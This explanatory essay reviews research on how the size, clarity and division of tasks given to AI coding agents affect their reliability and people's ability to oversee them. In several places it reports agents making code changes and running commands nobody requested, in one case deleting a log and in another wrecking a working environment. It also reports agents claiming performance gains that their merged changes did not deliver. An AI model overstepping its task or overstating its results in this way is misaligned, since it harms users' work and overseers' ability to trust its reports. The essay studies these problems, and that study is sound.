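# How the size, clarity and division of delegated tasks affect AI agents' reliability and human oversight

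## What it means to size, specify and divide a task for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things like search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages. Given a bug report, an agent can open the project's files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last, so the person delegating the task cannot know in advance exactly what it will do.

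Software developers adopted agents first, and most of the evidence about delegating to agents comes from software. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface. A developer can delegate by writing an issue, a short description of a bug or a wanted feature, and assigning it to the agent, a practice that *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent typically responds with a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are merged, or accepted into the project. A pull request can contain a trivial edit or a complex new feature, depending largely on what the person asked for.

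### What the person decides

Task size is how much work the person hands over at once. It is usually measured by the time a skilled person would need, which can be very different from the time the agent runs. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person that long. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these durations directly with METR's estimate, because the time horizon measures task difficulty and the Claude Code figures measure elapsed time.

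The specification is the goal, context, limits and test of completion that the person gives the agent. It includes the scope, meaning what the task covers, what it leaves out and what the agent may change. Decomposition means dividing the task into subtasks that agents or people do separately and then combine, and granularity is how fine that division is. The person can divide the task or leave that to an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns subtasks to other agents and combines their results. Delegation also involves placing checkpoints, the points at which work stops until a person or a program approves it. The person can hand over the whole task in a single instruction, which is called one-shot delegation, or hand over one subtask at a time and review each result before the next, which is called incremental delegation.

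*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats duration, constraints, granularity and monitoring as separate aspects of a delegated task. It adds verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a result is correct, and reversibility, which matters once an agent can delete a database or send an email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly separates the user's supervisory role from the agent's ability, and distinguishes five such roles, from operator to observer. An agent's developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-scoped work.

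A task's size and its clarity are different things, though they are easy to confuse because big projects often come with little instruction. "Make the login page friendlier" is half an hour's work but could mean many things. Translating a large code library into another programming language so that all of its existing tests still pass could take a person weeks, yet one sentence can state both the goal and the test of completion. *RealSWE* (2026) offers some evidence that size and clarity vary separately. Of 1,229 tasks from two coding benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), only 403 stated every category of information the task required. The 381 that passed a further quality check were neither smaller nor easier than the 848 left out. In ordinary work, unlike in these benchmarks, larger tasks are probably somewhat less clear, since they have more to specify and people do not write proportionally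 longer instructions.

### One feature, delegated three ways

A developer might want to add single sign-on to a web application so that customers' employees can log in with their work accounts. This would take someone who knows the code about a day. When a user clicks "log in", the application sends the browser to the employer's identity provider, the service that holds those accounts. The provider checks the password and returns a signed message identifying the user. The application then has to verify the signature, find the matching account and open a session.

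She can delegate this as a single task. She gives the agent one instruction and later receives one pull request, which changes perhaps thirty files. The instruction might be four words long or two pages. The four-word version doesn't specify which providers to support, what happens to people who already have passwords, or whether a new user from a recognised employer gets an account automatically. The agent will decide all three points, whether or not it mentions them.

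Or she can divide the job into five parts: the provider settings, the redirect and signature check, the matching of people to existing accounts, sessions and logging out, and an administrator's page. She reviews each part before letting the agent start the next, so she can catch a bad rule for matching accounts at the third review, before the agent has built sessions on top of it. However, the reviews interrupt her five times, and she has to divide the job in sensible places.

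In the remaining arrangement, an orchestrator receives the whole request and splits it into twenty subtasks. One agent writes the signature check, another writes tests for it, a third changes the database, and so on. The orchestrator then assembles the pieces. Anthropic recommends this pattern for complex work whose subtasks nobody can predict. The developer may still see what she saw in the first case, one request going out and one large pull request coming back, so splitting the work into twenty subtasks does not necessarily give her twenty separate reviews.

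### Whether it works, and whether anyone can tell

Suppose the finished feature matches people to accounts by email address without checking that the login provider has verified the address. An attacker could then register a colleague's address with a provider that doesn't verify addresses and log in to the colleague's account. Every ordinary login would still work, and every test would pass. Reliability concerns how often agents produce flaws like this, and oversight concerns whether the developer notices them before release. A way of delegating can improve one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse.

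Reliability has two parts: how often the result is right, and how consistently it is right when the agent repeats the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the second by running every task five times. If $p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, their consistency score is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

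A task on which the agent always succeeds, or always fails, contributes 1. A task on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. Now compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time overall. One solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every attempt and scores 1. The other has a 60% chance on each task, and with enough runs its score settles at 0.04. A developer can learn which jobs to give the first agent. With the second, if runs are independent, five attempts at single sign-on would yield at least one success 99% of the time and five successes only 8% of the time. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency throughout: agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. A benchmark score from a single run cannot reveal this. (Their full notion of reliability is wider, and also takes in robustness to disturbances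 and whether an agent's stated confidence is trustworthy.)

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as requiring people to monitor a system's operation and output and to intervene when necessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone is unreliable and that some agent actions are difficult or impossible to undo, so people need to assess the work while it is under way. For example, if an agent deletes live customer accounts while testing a new login feature, even a perfect review of its pull request comes too late to prevent the deletion.

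*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch defects in a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the checks that participants could run but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were) from behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect).

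Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### What each measure leaves out

Benchmarks are the most common measure of reliability. A typical coding benchmark gives the agent an issue from a real project and grades the resulting code with automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' judgments, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The adjustment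 was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest agents were from late 2025.

The tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used successor benchmark, are broken, with some tests rejecting correct solutions and others accepting incomplete ones. Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to a maintainer's judgment. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades solutions against detailed criteria for whether code is fit to merge, and the best model scored 45.5% at its launch in October. But this kind of grading does not test whether the person who asked for the work would have spotted the failures.

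Whether a pull request is merged depends on a person's decision as well as the agent's work, so merge rates mix reliability with human oversight. A merge may mean that the work was good or that nobody checked it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-examined 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Eighteen delivered the gain, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix did anything.

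Some faults in merged code come to light later, when developers reverse or repair it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, over 90 days, developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and those by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. These figures call for some caution, because such results can depend on the method of analysis. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed how long the same merged code lasted in 88 different ways. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did once they allowed for lines in the same project tending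 to change together. Reversals also miss faults that nobody has found, so the email flaw could remain in the application for years while the work counted as a success.

Review time measures how much effort oversight takes, but a shorter time is not always better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of an agent's actions and cut the time people spent finding errors, which is an improvement. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, people spent less time on tasks where they missed the hidden defect (5.8 minutes) than on tasks where they resolved it (10.8 minutes). To interpret review time, researchers need to know how many errors were present and how many the reviewers caught. They can know the total when they plant the errors themselves, but in practice this has meant small exercises.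 A company's records contain the errors its reviewers found but not the number they missed.

### Why records of real work mislead

Comparing thousands of real delegations, whole against divided, cannot replace experiments, because people choose which tasks to delegate and how. Suppose dividing a task makes no difference, and agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones either way. A sensible developer tends to delegate easy tasks whole and divide hard ones. If 80% of her whole tasks are easy and 80% of her divided tasks are hard, her records will show 82% success for whole tasks and 58% for divided ones, so dividing will look harmful even though it has no effect.

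Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, or because complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that a project's core developers delegate mainly documentation and testing, while occasional contributors spread their requests evenly and more often merge the results without running any checks. The kind of task also matters a good deal. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects accepted 59.6% of Codex's pull requests for tests and 88.6% of those for routine chores. Apparent differences in quality can also reflect differences in size. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) counted code-quality problems in 1,210 merged fixes by five agents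 and found that the gaps between agents largely vanished after adjusting for how much code each had changed.

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 projects. Overall, pull requests with and without an agent's involvement changed test code almost equally often, about 60% of the time. But among pull requests of equal size within the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. Adjusting for project and size cannot account for which tasks developers chose to give the agents.

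Randomisation is the standard solution, but it can fail if people choose which tasks enter the experiment. METR (2026) paid 57 open-source developers to submit their own tasks, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were therefore probably missing, and METR called its estimate of the time saved a probable lower bound. Better evidence about delegation comes from fixed tasks and from ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system, such as the orchestrator or half of the specification, to measure its effect.

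There are three views on how the developer should delegate her day's work. Some people would have her hand over one small piece at a time and check each before the next. Others would have her specify the whole feature well, let the agent finish, and put her effort into checking the result. A third group would have her keep dividing the work until a program can check every part. They disagree about whether agents fail more as tasks grow, whether dividing a task prevents more errors than recombining the parts creates, and whether people catch more errors when they review more often.

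## The case for small tasks with a human check after each

People who favour small tasks would have the developer delegate single sign-on in five parts, and read and try each part before the agent starts the next. Their main reason is that mistakes, such as the bad rule for matching accounts, take longer to fix as more work depends on them. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be in any of the five parts and spoils everything built after it. The agent would then have to redo three parts on average if the developer checked only at the end, but just one if the developer checked after each part. The parts of a real feature usually depend less on each other, so checking each one probably saves less work than this.

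Developers who use agents describe errors building up in this way. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and analysed 102 Reddit discussion threads. One developer complained that over a long session the agent starts to build on its own earlier assumptions. Another ran the most relevant test automatically after every edit, so that the agent would learn of a fault before it "stacks three more edits on a broken base". A program did that checking, so the example supports early checking more than human checking. Park and colleagues did not measure how many errors early checks prevent, and leave the effectiveness of these practices to future studies.

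Small changes also make a fault easier to find. If a developer receives thirty changed files and the login fails, she has to work out which change is responsible, in code she didn't write. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, most of them at Microsoft. One divided work into separately testable chunks with few side effects. Others said small tasks confined the agent's changes to a few files and functions. One added that an agent with more to fill in has to make decisions without knowing the rest of the application, and tends to produce code that fits in badly.

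An agent may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. The developer might know that some customers' employees share one email address, and not think to mention it until she sees code that matches accounts by email. Better instructions only partly solve this, because she can't list everything she knows and may not realise which parts matter. One developer observed by Park and colleagues said that a plan never captures all of his intent, and that the gaps become visible only at review. Agents seldom ask about such gaps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions from open-source developers. In these sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half.

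Some developers also check each step to keep understanding their own software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their early advantage. The experiment is a reason to worry about delegating without understanding, but it doesn't show that frequent checks would have prevented the loss.

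### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

The main figures supporting this view come from *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025 the researchers watched 19 Microsoft developers work on open issues in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Each developer had about an hour with the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they wrote 269 prompts on 33 issues. They dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the reported problem was real, and solved 16 of the other 29. An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it, either as it stood or, in six cases, after some further configuration or testing.

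Developers who delegated incrementally succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who used one-shot delegation. The incremental developers also did more work, writing 11.0 prompts per issue compared with 7.0 for the one-shot group.

The study also supports the point about unwritten knowledge. Kumar and colleagues recorded when developers gave the agent expert knowledge, meaning knowledge of the code or the project's conventions that was not in the issue or the test logs. For example, one developer told the agent that the project doesn't usually set an upper limit on a version number. Developers solved 14 of the 22 issues on which they gave such knowledge, and 2 of the 7 on which they did not. They included it in 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of prompts asking for revisions. Among developers in managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. One would expect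 this difference if seeing the agent's mistakes reminds people what it needs to know.

Agents also did things nobody had asked for. After 38% of the prompts that did not request a code change, the agent changed code anyway. Sometimes this helped, and one developer said the agent had anticipated what he wanted. But agents also ran unrequested commands, which can be harder to undo than edits. In one session, the agent ran new tests that deleted the log a developer was reading. In another, a long series of commands damaged the working environment so badly that the developer gave up on the issue.

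Developers stopped the agent early 39% of the time when a response contained more than three actions, such as edits or commands, and 9% of the time when it contained three or fewer. One developer said he was uncomfortable when he couldn't track exactly what the agent was editing and where. This suggests people want small steps, but it is weak evidence that larger steps are worse, because a longer response also gives a person more time to interrupt.

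### Did the small steps cause the difference?

The gap of 45 percentage points is large, but the sample is small and the counts are unclear. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many issues the 83% and 38% are based on. Counts of 10 out of 12 and 6 out of 16 would fit both percentages and add up to the 16 successes. With those counts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the issues were independent, but they were not, because some developers worked on several. Elsewhere, the paper attributes 18 issues to the incremental developers and 15 to the rest, which would imply at least 17 successes at the reported rates. The researchers used no statistical tests and warned against generalising.

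The more serious problem is that developers chose their own strategy. One of them said he let the agent handle self-contained issues alone and guided it through issues that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the incremental developers had the harder issues, and the benefit of small steps could be larger than it looks. Other differences suggest it could be smaller. Incremental developers included expert knowledge in 64% of their requests for code, compared with 47% for one-shot developers, and they read the existing code more often. Developers also solved 11 of 14 issues when they wrote some of the code by hand, compared with 5 of 15 when they didn't.

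Small steps may have prompted people to share what they knew, or people who knew the project well may have found it easier both to divide the work and to correct the agent. The second explanation has some support, since developers with more than ten recent commits to the project gave expert knowledge in 70% of their requests for code, against 48% for the others. If familiarity was the real cause, telling a newcomer to delegate in small steps would help much less than one would expect from the 83% figure.

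Another problem is that *Sharp Tools* measured success by the developer's own satisfaction. A developer who has checked every step may be satisfied because the code is right, or because it has become familiar. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed a hidden defect in code were usually still confident in that code. *Sharp Tools* therefore cannot separate the agent's success from the developer's ability to judge it.

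The model is also long out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a 2026 model, or to have randomly assigned developers to small steps or whole tasks. *SWE-Together* (2026) gives some reason to expect a smaller gap today. It rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions and had a simulated user correct the agent when necessary. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. A check after each step should therefore catch fewer errors now on tasks of the same size, though people may give better agents larger tasks.

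The closest controlled studies address somewhat different questions. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) reports 64 runs that compared an ordinary prompt with an explicit statement of the task, the agent's authority and the conditions for accepting the work. On small tasks, the explicit version made the result easier to review but no more likely to be correct. The study used AI models as reviewers and did not vary the size of the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with a person involved than alone, but a person can be involved without checking every small step.

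*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant with two other tools, one that divided an analysis into steps and one that divided it into broader phases. Users felt more in control and more confident with the tools that divided the work, but a highly structured division could be mentally tiring. Feeling in control benefits users, but it doesn't mean the analysis contained fewer errors.

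Baumann and colleagues have more recent data on outcomes. In 41% of their sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, and in 34% the agent and the developer both contributed. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. The median cost per 100 lines was $2.71 and $0.92, respectively. Part of both gaps arises because the shared sessions include lines that a person typed, which cost nothing to generate and tend to contain fewer vulnerabilities. The sessions are also grouped by who wrote the code, which is only loosely related to how much the developer delegated at once. I expect close involvement to help, but these figures don't show how much of the help comes from small steps.

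### How experienced developers keep control

Delegating in small steps was common among experienced developers in 2025, whatever its effect. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October, all with at least three years of professional experience. "Vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, in which a person trusts the agent and largely ignores the code. The 13 observed developers worked on their own tasks for 45 minutes while thinking aloud.

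The median developer asked the agent to carry out 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers had prepared plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. Another listed every step of a new feature in a single prompt, then told the agent to do only the first. Developers can therefore make a long plan in advance and still give the agent small tasks.

Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working within their own expertise. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, although they watched its decisions and tested the program. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations. Checks were most thorough where the developer already knew the subject, so frequent checks may not protect people working outside their expertise.

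The survey asked which tasks people preferred to do with agents and which without. The researchers then counted how many responses described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
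| Producing finished code without human changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks, not necessarily big | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Big tasks, not necessarily complex | 1 | 7 |
| Replacing human judgment | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Few people mentioned size alone as a reason not to delegate a task. They more often kept work that required knowledge of the business or the existing code, or where a mistake would be serious. For example, a developer adding single sign-on would write the rule for matching accounts and delegate the administrator's page, even if the page took longer to build.

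Huang and colleagues did not test whether these habits produced better software. They also recruited survey respondents from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, who probably like agents more than most developers do. The habits were already changing in 2025. One respondent said that a few months earlier he had needed to divide work into small tasks, but that newer models handled larger ones surprisingly well. One of the observed developers had used agents to move a project to a different software library in three days and had found no bugs since. He thought the move would have taken him two weeks alone.

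By 2026, developers had begun to share the work of dividing tasks with the agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) first examined the writings of four prominent developers who had adopted agents by 2025. In those writings, people did all the dividing into reviewable pieces. The researchers then surveyed 171 agent users in August and September 2026, though the sample was mostly German and not representative. Of these users, 27% thought a person should do most or all of the dividing, while 43% would leave it mainly or wholly to the agent. But 86% wanted a person to make most or all of the final judgment that a change is ready to release. A final judgment is a much weaker safeguard than a check after every part, so the survey supports human review in general more than it supports small steps.

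### The price in time and attention

People who hold this view accept that it takes more human time. In *Sharp Tools*, developers who worked incrementally wrote over 50% more prompts than the others. Cursor allows people to do something else while the agent runs, but developers watched it work for 84% of prompts. Small steps can also mean more reading. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. The amount of code to read is also growing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents.

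A simple calculation gives an idea of when the extra checks are worth it. Let $W$ be the time the developer would lose if the agent had to redo the whole feature, $n$ the number of equal parts, and $q$ the chance that one part contains a flaw that spoils everything after it. Let $h$ be the time she loses to each extra interruption, beyond the reading she would have to do anyway. If she would catch the flaw whenever she looked, checking after every part saves time on average when

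$$h < \frac{qW}{2n}$$

If redoing the feature would take her 100 minutes and the chance of such a flaw is one half, then checking after each of five parts saves time on average only if each interruption takes less than five minutes. With twenty parts, the limit is 75 seconds. So even someone who accepts the argument for early checks has a reason to stop dividing the task at some point.

Faster agents make $W$ smaller, since the developer loses little when an agent can redo a part in a few minutes, but they don't shorten her interruptions. I think this considerably weakens the argument from wasted work. The agent's speed matters less if she cannot undo its actions, or if she would overlook a flaw in a large change but catch it in a small one. Studies of pull request size bear on whether she would catch more flaws in small changes, and studies of approval fatigue bear on whether she would still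 be paying attention by the twentieth check.

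## The case for handing over the whole task and checking the result

The developer could instead spend an hour writing down what single sign-on has to do, give the whole feature to one agent, and come back when it has finished. People who favour this approach argue that one agent that sees the whole job makes decisions that fit together, while agents working on separate parts can't see each other's decisions. They also argue that the developer's attention is most useful at the start, when she says what she wants, and at the end, when she judges whether she got it. The first argument concerns reliability and the second mostly concerns oversight, so someone could accept either without the other.

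### Decisions that nobody wrote down

The agent that matches people to accounts might identify them by the permanent ID that the login provider sends, because people sometimes change their email addresses. Another agent, building the administrator's page at the same time, may look people up by email. Each part passes its own tests, but the page can't find anyone whose address has changed. A single agent would probably have used the same identifier in both places, because its earlier code would still be in its context, the text a model can draw on when choosing its next step.

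Yan (2025) made this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the developer of Devin. Yan considers a common design in which an orchestrator hands parts of a task to subagents. Suppose the task is to copy Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The subagent building the moving background misunderstands and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The subagent building the bird makes one that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine these two mistaken parts into a game.

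Yan thinks that sending the original request to both subagents isn't enough, because the user and the agent have usually discussed the task at some length, and the agent may have read files before deciding how to divide it. Any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan therefore recommends giving subagents the full record of what earlier agents did. But two subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may come out in different styles. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. Yan advises ruling out, by default, any design that leaves agents unaware of each other's decisions, and using a single agent that works through the task in order.

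A long task can exceed one agent's context. Yan suggested using a separate model to condense the history into its main events and decisions, but warned that this is hard to do well and that the agent would still reach a limit eventually. The summary can also omit a decision that a later step needs, so a single agent on a very long task can have a milder version of the same problem.

Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions, as Claude Code's usually did at the time. Anthropic described a research system whose agents search for information in parallel. These agents are less likely to conflict because searching doesn't change anything.

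Dividing a task does more damage when the parts share more decisions. Suppose two agents must make $k$ decisions the same way without consulting each other, and they agree on each with probability $a$, independently of the rest. Their parts then fit together with probability $a^k$. If they agree 90% of the time, the parts have a 35% chance of fitting together when they share ten decisions and an 81% chance when they share two. The developer can reduce $k$ by settling decisions in the specification or by dividing the task where the parts have little in common. Copies of one model may also agree more often than people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a new branch of the code the same name.

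Similar habits help less when the agents have different instructions. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, gave teams of agents an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The agent calculating tax was told to pass on an unrounded figure, and the next agent was told to round everything once at the end. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. In the smaller teams, one agent had both steps and could see how they fitted together. Since four agents did as well as two, the result is evidence against dividing the work between those two steps, but only weak evidence against dividing it at all.

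Newer models seem better at sharing information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to pool their facts to find the best option. With most models, the groups chose correctly 17–36% of the time, compared with about 85% for Claude Mythos 5. Single agents given all the facts scored close to 100%.

However, the shared-context argument isn't a reason to avoid checkpoints. If one agent builds single sign-on in five stages and the developer reviews each stage within the same session, the agent keeps its earlier decisions in context. Yan objects to several agents writing at once. The case for leaving one agent alone until it finishes therefore depends on how people should spend their attention.

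### What Cognition has said since

In March 2026, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* announced that one Devin could assign work to others, on the grounds that an agent with too much to do in one session loses focus and does each part less well. The change from Yan's position is smaller than it looks, because the suggested uses were mostly jobs whose parts share few decisions, such as testing an application page by page or checking each package for security problems.

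A month later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that systems with several agents worked if only one of them wrote code and the others contributed advice. Large groups of agents writing in parallel were still not widely used. Yan also reported that the new managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and overestimated what information their subagents could see. The 2025 essay had warned about much the same communication failures. The advice to keep a single writer is somewhat at odds with a product in which several Devins can change code at once, though the coordinating Devin is meant to give them separate pieces and resolve any conflicts.

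Cognition has a second agent review Devin's pull requests, and it finds an average of two bugs in each, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that this worked best when the reviewer started without any of the writer's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it can question an insecure design that the user asked for by mistake. It also has less text to read, which makes it better at noticing details. This finding qualifies the original argument, because shared context may help an agent write consistent code but make it worse at finding its own mistakes.

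Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) takes a similar position on agents for business customers. It reports that, across several companies, a single agent that loads instructions and tools when it needs them frequently produced better results than a team of specialised subagents, often at lower cost. It still recommends subagents when one agent's context becomes too full, tasks can run in parallel, or one agent struggles to choose the right tools. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the article, describes a customer-support agent that became faster after agents were merged but began answering a question about a delivery date itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and both Anthropic and Cognition sell the kind of system they advise on.

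### Where people put their attention

Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* describes a future in which engineers spend more of their time structuring problems while agents do the work. It says Devin already commits 89% of the code from Cognition's own engineers. That figure shows how much the company delegates, but not whether the engineers are better at spotting bad work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript, separating planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, which is roughly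 the division of labour that supporters of whole-task delegation recommend.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating reflected how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, which can be quite different from programming knowledge. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticing a case it handled wrongly.

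Each prompt typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model rated the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit (a saved set of code changes). By this standard, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. At least partial success was more common, at 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of the more expert ones.

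Expertise was also associated with better recovery. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who know the subject can presumably recognise that something has gone wrong and tell the agent what to do about it, which helps whether they check the work five times or once.

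### What the expertise figures leave open

Experts give agents more to do per instruction and succeed more often, but their expertise may cause both, so this doesn't show that other people should delegate more at once. Someone who knows how logins work can write an instruction that keeps an agent usefully busy for longer, and can also tell when the result is right. A novice who copied the size of the expert's requests would not gain that knowledge. Testing the effect of size would require comparing large and small delegations by equally expert people on similar tasks, whereas Anthropic compared people with different levels of expertise.

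Anthropic tried to account for differences between the sessions. It compared success rates only among sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and with users who either all worked in software or all didn't. A similar adjustment to the number of actions leaves an increase of about 9% per level of expertise, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. The unadjusted difference is 140%, so much of the difference in delegation seems to reflect who the users were, what they were doing and which model they used.

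The measures of success and expertise are also linked, because Anthropic had a model judge both from the same transcript. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and tests that pass then count as hard evidence of success. A session that goes badly may make its user look less knowledgeable. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, but Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

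Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after the session, so a login feature that trusts unverified email addresses could still count as a verified success. The choice of email matching might also count as an execution decision, which people mostly leave to Claude. People may therefore make 70% of the planning decisions and still leave Claude the decisions with the worst consequences.

Finally, these sessions are not really examples of handing over a whole task and checking the result at the end, since they typically contained about four exchanges and an action can be as small as reading a file. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, where an agent would be most likely to work through a large task alone. The results suggest that knowledgeable people can manage with fewer instructions, but they don't show that one instruction is enough. In *Sharp Tools*, developers who worked incrementally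 succeeded more often, which is some evidence against relying on one instruction, though those developers also chose their own strategy.

### When the result is too large to read

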